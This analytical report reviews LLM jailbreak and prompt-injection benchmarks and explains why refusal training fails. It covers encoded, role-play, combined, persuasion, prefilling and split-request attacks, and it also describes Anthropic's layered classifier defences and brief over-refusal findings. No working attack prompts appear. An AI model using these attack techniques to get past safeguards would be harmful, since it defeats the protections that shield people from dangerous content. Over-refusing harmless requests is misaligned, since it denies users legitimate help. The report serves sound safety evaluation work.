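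For injection attacks alone, a single ranking of models seems fairly meaningful. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. No model withstood them all. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre contributed to the analysis, reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. If each model had its own separate weak spots, the attacks would not have transferred in one direction like this.

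The absolute rates depend much more on the test than the rankings do. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, while attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time in Anthropic's own browser test. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office assistants in 147 scenarios, and every model failed most of them.

The developers' own documents don't show customers which model resists attacks best, because the companies use different tests. Among the four companies whose disclosures VentureBeat compared, Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark and a browser test, OpenAI used an internal test, and Meta had no equivalent document for a closed model.

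### Fifteen attempts and one

The tracker's injection rates cover 15 attempts, so a single attack succeeds less often than they suggest. If the attempts are independent, a 15-attempt rate p corresponds to a single-attempt rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/15):

Gemini 4 Argon: 1 − (1 − 0.023)^(1/15) ≈ 0.155%

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 1 − (1 − 0.943)^(1/15) ≈ 17%

On this basis, a single attack would be about 112 times as likely to succeed on Nemotron, an open-weight Nvidia model, as on Argon. The success rates for 15 attempts differ by a factor of only 41.

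The attempts are almost certainly not independent, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Working backwards from 63% on the same assumption would give a single-attempt rate of only 1.0%, about a fifth of the measured 4.7%.

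The rates of 0.155% and 17% are therefore minimums, provided that the attempts are equally strong on average. At the opposite extreme, either every attempt in a scenario would succeed or none would, so a single attempt would have the same success rate as a set of 15. Argon's true single-attempt rate is between 0.155% and 2.3%, and Nemotron's is between 17% and 94.3%.

Attacks can also be near-copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which two automated tools attacked a small model on 560 tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other version.

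The researchers attribute this partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks. Fifteen rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 15 separate ones. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

Attackers also vary in how often they succeed. According to Gray Swan's contest figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of them achieved any breaks. The average success rate of 2.8% per message therefore combines the results of a minority who succeeded repeatedly with those of a majority who never succeeded.

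### Chemical and biological safeguards under pressure

Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological results as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% for biology therefore isn't comparable with Argon's 2.3% for injection, which covers 15 attempts. Over 15 equally strong biological jailbreak attempts, the chance of at least one success against Astra could be anywhere from 2.9% to about 36%, depending on how much the successes cluster. An attacker who learned from each reply could have a higher chance.

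iAfrica gives no figures for how far these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, but the tracker's finding that they do fits the UK AI Security Institute's experience with persistent experts. It also means that the low single-attempt rates on the tracker's front page shouldn't reassure anyone about a determined attacker.

The tracker and FAR.AI's leaderboard differ on which domain is harder to attack. FAR.AI found biology the hardest domain to attack on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan's biological jailbreaks worked slightly more often than its chemical ones. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most of a domain's requests, and a model may resist those attacks but still occasionally comply with a harmful request.

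### The same replies under different scoring rules

A study of three Anthropic models shows how much a ranking can change when only the scoring rule changes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used HackAgent, an open-source tool in which one language model writes attacks on another. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later.

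All three models received the same 7,826 harmful requests under two kinds of attack. One was a tree search, which tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising. The other was a single persuasive rewording of each request.

| Confirmed successes | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
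| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

An attempt counted as answered if the model returned any text, including a written refusal. The published rates imply that Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of the tree-search attempts and Fable 5 about 52%. Dividing by these shares gives the second row:

Opus 4.8: 8.52 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 10.1

Fable 5: 5.02 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 9.7

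Fable 5's clear lead shrinks to 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Under persuasion, its lead remains large either way.

The rate over all attempts is more useful for deciding which system is safer to release, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply. The empty replies may well have come from a filter around the model. If so, the rate among answered attempts is a better measure of the model itself, although the two models answered different sets of prompts. Franco sent no harmless requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 also gives ordinary users empty replies.

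A fast scorer picked out the likely successes, and five judge models from five companies then reviewed them. A reply counted as a success only if at least four judges found it harmful. Franco used this rule because a single judge often counts a reply as a success when it starts cooperatively but contains nothing harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the candidate replies harmful, while the other four judges rated between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful, so in practice the rule usually required all four of the others to agree.

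Because Franco kept each judge's verdict, the study can show the result of other rules. These rates combine both kinds of attack.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule for counting a reply as harmful. If one judge's vote is enough, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have nearly the same rate of harmful replies, but if all five judges must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is three times that of Opus 4.8. Evidently, many of Opus 4.8's bad replies were borderline, while more of Fable 5.1's were clearly harmful.

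The figures for Fable 5.1 call for some caution because Franco attacked it with a newer model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain all of its decline from Fable 5, partly because the tree-search gap disappears among answered attempts, but the table still shows a gap, with 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Franco also argues, more convincingly, that tree search worked only about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 for child-safety requests, and a stronger attacker wouldn't make a model safer. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size.

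The mix of topics in a benchmark also affects the ranking. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. On criminal and economic requests, Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three models, with attacks succeeding 13.52% of the time. A benchmark about hacking would therefore rank Fable 5.1 far ahead of Opus 4.8, while one about fraud would probably rank Opus 4.8 higher.

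### How often the judges are wrong

Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons judge against human labels for 859 replies. The judge marked 16.4% of the harmful replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as harmful. They had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to cause more false alarms.

The judge's false-alarm rate across the whole benchmark must be lower than 37.9%. At that rate, it would have marked at least 37.9% of replies unsafe even if all of them were safe, but the published rate under attack was only 18.65%. The 859 replies were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's own, so these error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores.

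Nine human reviewers labelled the same 40 replies and agreed fairly well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed less on the two underlying questions of whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and whether it helps someone carry it out (0.63). A single reviewer then labelled each of the other 819 replies, so those labels are less certain.

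An example shows how errors that depend on a model's style can distort a ranking. Suppose two models both give harmful replies 10% of the time, and the judge catches 84% of these. It also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe replies and 15% of the second's. The measured rates are then

first model: 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.9%

second model: 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.9%

The second model looks much worse, although the two are equally safe. Maple and colleagues warn that their judge's errors may vary with the length and format of replies. Franco found a related problem in a sample of confirmed jailbreaks. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful material. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would make models that answer this way look safer than they are.

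### Safety scores and capability

A model's general ability can affect its safety score for reasons unrelated to its safety training. Maple and colleagues describe an ability threshold that researchers have repeatedly found for encoded requests. A model below it replies harmlessly only because it can't decode the request, so making the model more capable could worsen its score unless its safety training covered such requests.

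The overall link was weak in the contest Davies analysed and in Young's comparison of model sizes. It could still be stronger on tests with easier attacks, where understanding what the user wants might be enough for a model to refuse.

Cisco's researchers warn that relying only on single-prompt tests, such as HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate, risks "safetywashing", according to SC Media. A developer could present improvement on a narrow test as evidence that its model is safe in general.

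### Who pays and who gains

Cisco's criticism of other benchmarks promotes its own leaderboard and security products. Cisco has since formed a commercial link with Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks. Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026) reports that Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its AI Defense product. The announcement came in November 2026, about six months after the study in which Claude models did well, so it is not evidence that the study was biased. The link matters more for future editions of the leaderboard.

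Gray Swan has the most complicated interests. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its platform's users and announces a $40 million investment in the company. Leading AI companies also helped it offer prizes for its relaunched public contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) puts the prizes at $300,000. Gray Swan sells software that detects prompt injections, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. On 2 December, it added injection results for its own version of Nemotron, the model with the worst score.

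PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. The injection results show no obvious favouritism, as Google came first and Nvidia, with which Gray Swan had developed 12 new benchmarks, came last.

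Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write the MLCommons benchmark. It covered only open-weight systems, so no company risked a bad score for a closed flagship model. MLCommons also plans to offer benchmarking as a service. Franco's institute develops HackAgent, which gains attention when it breaks well-known models. One of Anthropic's models ranks first in the company's own injection figures.

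FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it wants developers to adopt its Minimal Standard, and a dramatic gap between companies supports its argument. The disputed hundredfold figure is in the title of its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI, Cisco and Scale AI all found Gemini models much easier to jailbreak than the leading Claude and GPT models of the time. Their agreement adds some credibility to this finding because their interests are different enough and none had an obvious reason to want that result.

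## Why disguised and multi-step requests get past refusal training

Researchers have several explanations for why a model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request in disguise. The explanations are compatible, but each points to a different weakness, and so to a different reason why one model might resist better than another.

### Being helpful against being safe

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later papers still build on. First, developers train a model towards several aims at once, and an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict. Suppose the assistant that is keeping Mia's bicycle secret starts a guessing game with her, and the rules require a truthful answer to every question. Mia asks whether her present is a bicycle. The assistant must either break the rules of a harmless game, which its training discourages, or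 disobey the family's instruction.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what the training rewards. GPT-4 built on the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which in simplified form maximises

human-preference score − a × drift from the earlier model + b × skill at predicting ordinary text

Safe replies raise the first term. The other two terms are higher when the model still writes much as it did before this training, and the weights a and b set how much they count. Wei and colleagues argue that size alone won't remove the trade-off between safe replies and the model's earlier way of writing, because a larger model trained in this way faces it too.

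They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, using two simple techniques that created a conflict between following instructions and refusing. They also wrote a control version of each technique, with similar wording but without the conflict. On GPT-4, one technique worked on 8 of the 32 requests and its control on none. The other worked on 7 and its control on 2. With so few requests, the second difference could be due to chance, but the first is hard to explain by chance.

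Developers don't always have to make a model less helpful to make it more resistant. The FORTRESS results partly fit such a trade-off, but o1 did fairly well on both risk and over-refusal. OpenAI's safe-completions training also removes some of the conflict between these goals by giving no credit for unsafe help.

### Abilities that safety training did not cover

The second cause is that a model learns to read many languages, formats and codes from an enormous amount of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that it has never learned to refuse.

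This can make a more capable model easier to jailbreak. Wei and colleagues sent the same encoded requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, giving harmful replies to 3% and unclear replies to 91%. GPT-4 could read the code, but its safety training had not kept up with that ability, and it gave harmful replies to 34%.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3, also from 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack in the test failed on it, while the best of them worked on three quarters of the requests to GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it was reacting to the form of the prompt. Maple and colleagues suspect something similar in the models that looked safer under attack. The training didn't protect Claude against other kinds of attack. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28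 attacks tried on Claude worked.

Combining attacks exposes more gaps in refusal training. Three simple techniques worked on 0, 5 and 12 of the requests to Claude v1.3, so trying each in turn could have worked on at most 17. One prompt that combined all three worked on 21, including at least four requests on which no single technique had worked. The combination may have taken the model further from anything in its safety training, but it also created a conflict between aims, so the result can't separate the two causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combines techniques that a model resists one at a time.

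If refusal training covers attacks unevenly, each model should have its own weak spots, depending on which attacks its developer prepared for. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Claude was weakest against questions framed as history and o3 against encoded text, which fits this prediction. NIST found that prompt injections transferred between models in only one direction, which fits less well and suggests that some developers cover more attacks than others.

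### Refusals decided in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once a reply has opened with an apology and a refusal, the model is unlikely to continue with harmful content, because people rarely write that way.

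The team compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with and without safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how differently the two versions of a model predicted the next token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They also started replies from the Llama version that lacked safety training with an apology and a refusal, which alone cut its harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%.

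A simplified calculation shows why a shallow change can look like a thorough one:

chance of a harmful reply = chance of a harmful opening × chance of continuing after it

Suppose that after training, a model fails to open with a refusal for only 0.1% of harmful requests, but still continues harmfully in 90% of those cases. It then gives a harmful reply only 0.09% of the time and looks very safe. But if something in the prompt makes it open without a refusal, it gives a harmful reply 90% of the time.

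Standard training methods do little to teach a model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When the model learns from scores on its own replies, its replies to harmful requests soon all open with refusals, so it is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

Qi and colleagues tested whether deeper training would help by retraining the safety-trained Llama on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The table gives attack success rates on 330 harmful requests.

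| Attack | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for choosing each token | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement in the first two rows is unsurprising, because the model was retrained on exactly that situation. The last two rows are better evidence, because the retraining examples contained neither of those attacks. But the retrained model still failed on 18.4% of the requests with optimised text, so shallow refusals can't be the only cause. Retraining made the model slightly less useful on ordinary tasks, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

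Shallow refusals may also help explain why people can strip the safety training from open-weight models so quickly. Very brief further training on harmful examples raised the same Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the first few tokens of its replies most.

Later work confirms that training can also affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one on three models. The staged method increased the average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models already contain the information needed to stop late in a harmful reply. The further a model gets into such a reply, the more clearly its internal state separates harmful from harmless text. But the signal is clear only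 when the researchers insert one of the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the words of the reply itself.

This account applies most directly to attacks that manipulate the opening of a reply. It may extend to disguised requests, because a reply that opens as a story never reaches the point where the model learned to refuse. However, some of the jailbreaks that Franco confirmed had safe openings and still led to unsafe replies. The account may also fit reasoning models less well, since they can consider a request at length before starting the answer.

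Two models can therefore refuse plain requests equally often and still differ greatly once a reply has started badly.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a disguised request because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this distinction inside Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B.

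As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the end of many requests and took the difference:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They found a refusal direction in a similar way, using refused and accepted requests and a slightly later position, just before the model starts to reply. The two directions were nearly unrelated. In Llama 2, their similarity was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

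The researchers then added each direction to the hidden states. In one example, they gave the model a harmless request about how to "kill the lights" in a room and asked it whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no, so the two directions clearly do different things. The test is less conclusive about whether the refusal direction also carries some information about harm, because adding it pushes the model towards negative words in general, including "no".

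The separation helps explain over-refusal. When Llama 2 wrongly refused harmless requests, its harmfulness signal was usually low, as if the alarming words had triggered the refusal directly. Many jailbreaks succeeded even though the harmfulness signal still marked the request as harmful. The next table shows how often this happened among successful jailbreaks.

| Model | Optimised text | Ready-made template | Persuasive rewording |
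|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The signal also identified between 78.5% and 100% of the wrongly refused harmless requests as harmless, so these high figures don't come from marking everything as harmful.

Optimised text and templates mostly seem to have weakened refusal while leaving the detection of harm intact. Persuasion more often affected detection itself, and the internal signal of harm was missing in 25% to 58% of the successful persuasion attacks. Two models could therefore have the same attack success rate for different reasons and need different fixes. Better detection of disguised aims would help against persuasion but do little for a model that already detects the harm and answers anyway. A separate monitor that reads the internal signal might catch those cases.

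Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is much the same for all of them. Some jailbreaks might work across several domains because they suppress a shared refusal mechanism. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models in FAR.AI's leaderboard.

Timm and colleagues checked whether those four models recognised the 360 underlying requests as harmful by asking each model to label every request without answering it. Of the 1,440 labels, 1,439 were "harmful". But the team counted a blocked or refused attempt as a harmful label, so Claude's perfect score may only reflect its strict filters. The models also labelled only the plain requests, so the result doesn't show whether they recognised the disguised versions.

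Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests without any jailbreak, including seven about radiological and nuclear threats. It had labelled all but one of the 360 as harmful, so at least 14 of the 15 it answered were ones it had labelled harmful. Failure to detect the harm is an unlikely explanation for those answers, though a model may detect more harm when asked about it directly than when simply answering a request.

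### Harmless answers with a harmful sum

Splitting a request into parts raises a different problem, because the model may handle every part correctly. A café might keep its sauce recipe secret but tell customers about allergens. One member of a family asks a waiter whether the sauce contains mustard, and two others ask different waiters about celery and vinegar. Each waiter is right to answer truthfully, but the family can soon piece together much of the recipe by comparing the answers.

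No waiter made a mistake, and training them to spot requests for the recipe would not have helped, because nobody asked for it. Small answers also add up quickly, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. The café could refuse all questions about ingredients, but then customers with allergies couldn't check what was safe to eat.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a language model filter as a rule that passes permitted messages and replaces all others with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They argue that even if the filter judges every message accurately, a user can collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. The user needs to know how the pieces fit together, which limits how much a novice gains, although Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might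 supply that knowledge too.

They also make a broader argument about coded replies. A capable model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and under some code, any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one. A judge that sees only the reply and doesn't know which codes the user knows can't rule this out. If it must block any text that could stand for something forbidden, it has to block everything or nothing.

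The proof works, but its standard is unrealistically strict because it would also ban weather reports. A real judge can read both the user's request and the reply, and will often notice an instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues base a second argument on a theorem that no general procedure can determine what every possible computer program will do. They acknowledge that this theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

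The café problem doesn't depend on such extreme assumptions. It implies that differences in refusal training should matter little when an attacker spreads the questions over separate conversations or accounts, because any model that is good at answering ordinary questions will supply the pieces. Most benchmarks would also miss the problem, because they check for a harmful reply and no single reply is harmful. Within a single conversation, the model can see the earlier questions, so one model has more room to do better than another.

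### Whether any behaviour left possible can be prompted

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one:

model = α × bad component + (1 − α) × good component

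A prompt changes these weights because the model continues the kind of text it has been given. For example, a model might write like a pirate one time in a million. If each pirate sentence in a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the pirate component as from the ordinary one, it multiplies the odds of a pirate reply by ten. After six such sentences the odds are about even, and after eight they are about 100 to 1 in favor.

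The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring the model's behaviour within a small distance ε of the bad component's:

length = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad component. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about one to seven sentences. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even at the lowest β.

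The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the bad one behaves badly after every prompt. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad one. Prompts written by this copy changed the original model's behaviour within a few sentences. But they tested only personality and opinions, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration. Making a model's next sentence disagreeable is very different from getting it to write correct instructions for making a weapon.

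The theorem also concerns a model that runs without filters or intervention by its developer. It shows that a prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it, and the proof builds the prompt from the bad component, which outsiders don't have. Practical resistance can therefore improve greatly without contradicting the theorem, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Limiting prompt length could also help, and the theorem doesn't apply to behaviour with zero probability.

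Wolf and colleagues show that in a conversation, a model's own safe replies make an attack harder because they are further examples of good behaviour. The amount of text that guarantees a successful attack therefore grows with the amount the model has written. This is compatible with the higher attack success rates that most models showed in multi-turn tests, because the formula gives an amount of text that is sufficient, and an attacker who adapts to each reply may need much less.

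In the theory, models can differ in both α and β, and safety training may lower α while raising β. In the Llama experiments, β was about five times as high after safety training as before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### What experiments show and what is inferred

The firmest evidence comes from small open-weight models, because researchers can change their training or internal states and observe the effect. In these models, the first few tokens of a reply affect the rest of it, and deeper training makes several kinds of attack less successful. Harm recognition and refusal also respond to different internal changes. Wei and colleagues could vary only the prompts when testing GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and they describe their confirmation of both causes as indirect.

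The argument about split requests is logically sound, but Glukhov and colleagues didn't measure how often real attackers get something useful this way. Wolf and colleagues proved their theorem for a certain kind of mixture, and it is still unknown whether current models are close enough to such mixtures for the theorem to apply.

Any explanation of why the models rank as they do is an inference, because none of these studies changed one possible cause on its own in a current flagship model and measured the effect on its resistance. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls competing aims and uneven coverage a prominent hypothesis, but says the specific reasons for failure are still insufficiently understood. Developers are in the best position to find out, because they have copies of their models from before and after each stage of training.

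Uneven coverage seems the most likely main reason for the differences. It explains why resistance varies so much within a single model, as the UK institute found when it compared biological requests with others. A general conflict between helpfulness and safety, or a general habit of shallow refusal, would probably affect both kinds of request about equally. However, filters also differ between subjects and may account for part of the variation.

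## What the more resistant systems do differently

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose flagship models withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, have each spent more than a year building several layers of protection around their models. Timm and colleagues think this is why the models did so well. Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced multilayered defences with its ChatGPT Agent product in July.

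This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence is correlational. FAR.AI compared only four companies, which probably also differ in how they train their models to refuse. The companies disclose only part of their defences, so outsiders often can't tell which layers a company lacks. A better test would switch the defence layers of a single model on and off. FAR.AI tested only Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic could run the better test by comparing the two.

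FAR.AI's results for Gemini come closer to a controlled comparison. Biology was the only domain where Google's filters blocked many plain requests, and the only one where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The model was the same in every domain, so its general ability can't explain the difference. However, Google may also have given Gemini more safety training on biology. Grok's system blocked some plain chemistry requests, yet FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for chemistry.

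### How layers add up

Suppose a developer puts three filters around a model and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But if all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the second and third filters add nothing.

Even a fairly small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 5% of attacks are in a language that none of the filters can read. Each filter also misses another 5% of all attacks, independently of the others, so it still misses 10% in total. The share that gets through is now

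0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times as much as with fully independent misses. A developer may therefore gain more from a mediocre filter that works in a new way than from another good filter of the same kind.

False alarms add up too. If each of the three filters wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block up to 0.3%.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

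Anthropic has published the most detail about its layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic then used Claude to help generate many example requests and replies from these rules, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. It used these examples to train two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One checked what users wrote, and the other checked Claude's replies.

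The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the output classifier stops many common universal jailbreaks, while the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. This is much better evidence than a comparison between companies' models because only the classifiers changed. The main weakness is that Anthropic generated the prompts and ran the test itself.

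People who could adapt their attacks eventually did better. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude protected by classifiers. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, whereas in normal use it could respond to attacks.

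This version raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, though that increase could have been due to chance.

### Cheaper and better-informed classifiers

The first classifiers checked requests and replies separately, so they could miss a reply whose meaning depended on the request. Suppose Mia gets the assistant to call her bicycle "the umbrella". A filter that checks only the assistant's replies will find no mention of a bicycle in a remark about the umbrella's wheels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors that check each reply together with the request.

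The first successor, an exchange classifier, checks every exchange with a single fairly large model. The second is a two-stage system in which a small model checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger model. The third replaces the small model with a probe, a simple formula that uses the hidden states Claude already computes to score how harmful an exchange looks.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
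|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

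The savings come from how seldom the larger model has to run. In the two-stage system, the small model costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%. Taking the cost of running the larger model on everything as 1, the totals are

two-stage system: 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

probe and classifier: 0 + 0.055 ≈ 0.055

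which is about an eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of the newest system at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. At that price, computing cost is no longer a good reason for a developer to leave out this kind of protection, though building and testing it still takes a lot of work.

When the first stage uses little compute and passes only flagged exchanges to the second, the system catches an attack only if both stages flag it. Adding such a stage therefore doesn't multiply protection as three independent filters do. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. Developers set the first stage to flag many exchanges, which is tolerable because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

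The newest system gains some protection from using two different methods. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's, giving them nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the scores of the probe and a classifier were less closely correlated than those of two classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers, as expected if the probe and classifier miss different attacks.

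The evidence that the newest system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. At the older pair's rate of 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 3.7. The chance of finding no more than one would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

so the better result could be luck. The three successors together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is somewhat more convincing. But the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the target questions and the rewards partway through.

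### How many harmless requests the filters block

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% of traffic with the original classifiers to 0.05% with the newest system. However, the older pair of classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison refused only 0.073%. From that baseline, the fall is about a third, and the two systems in between refused even less.

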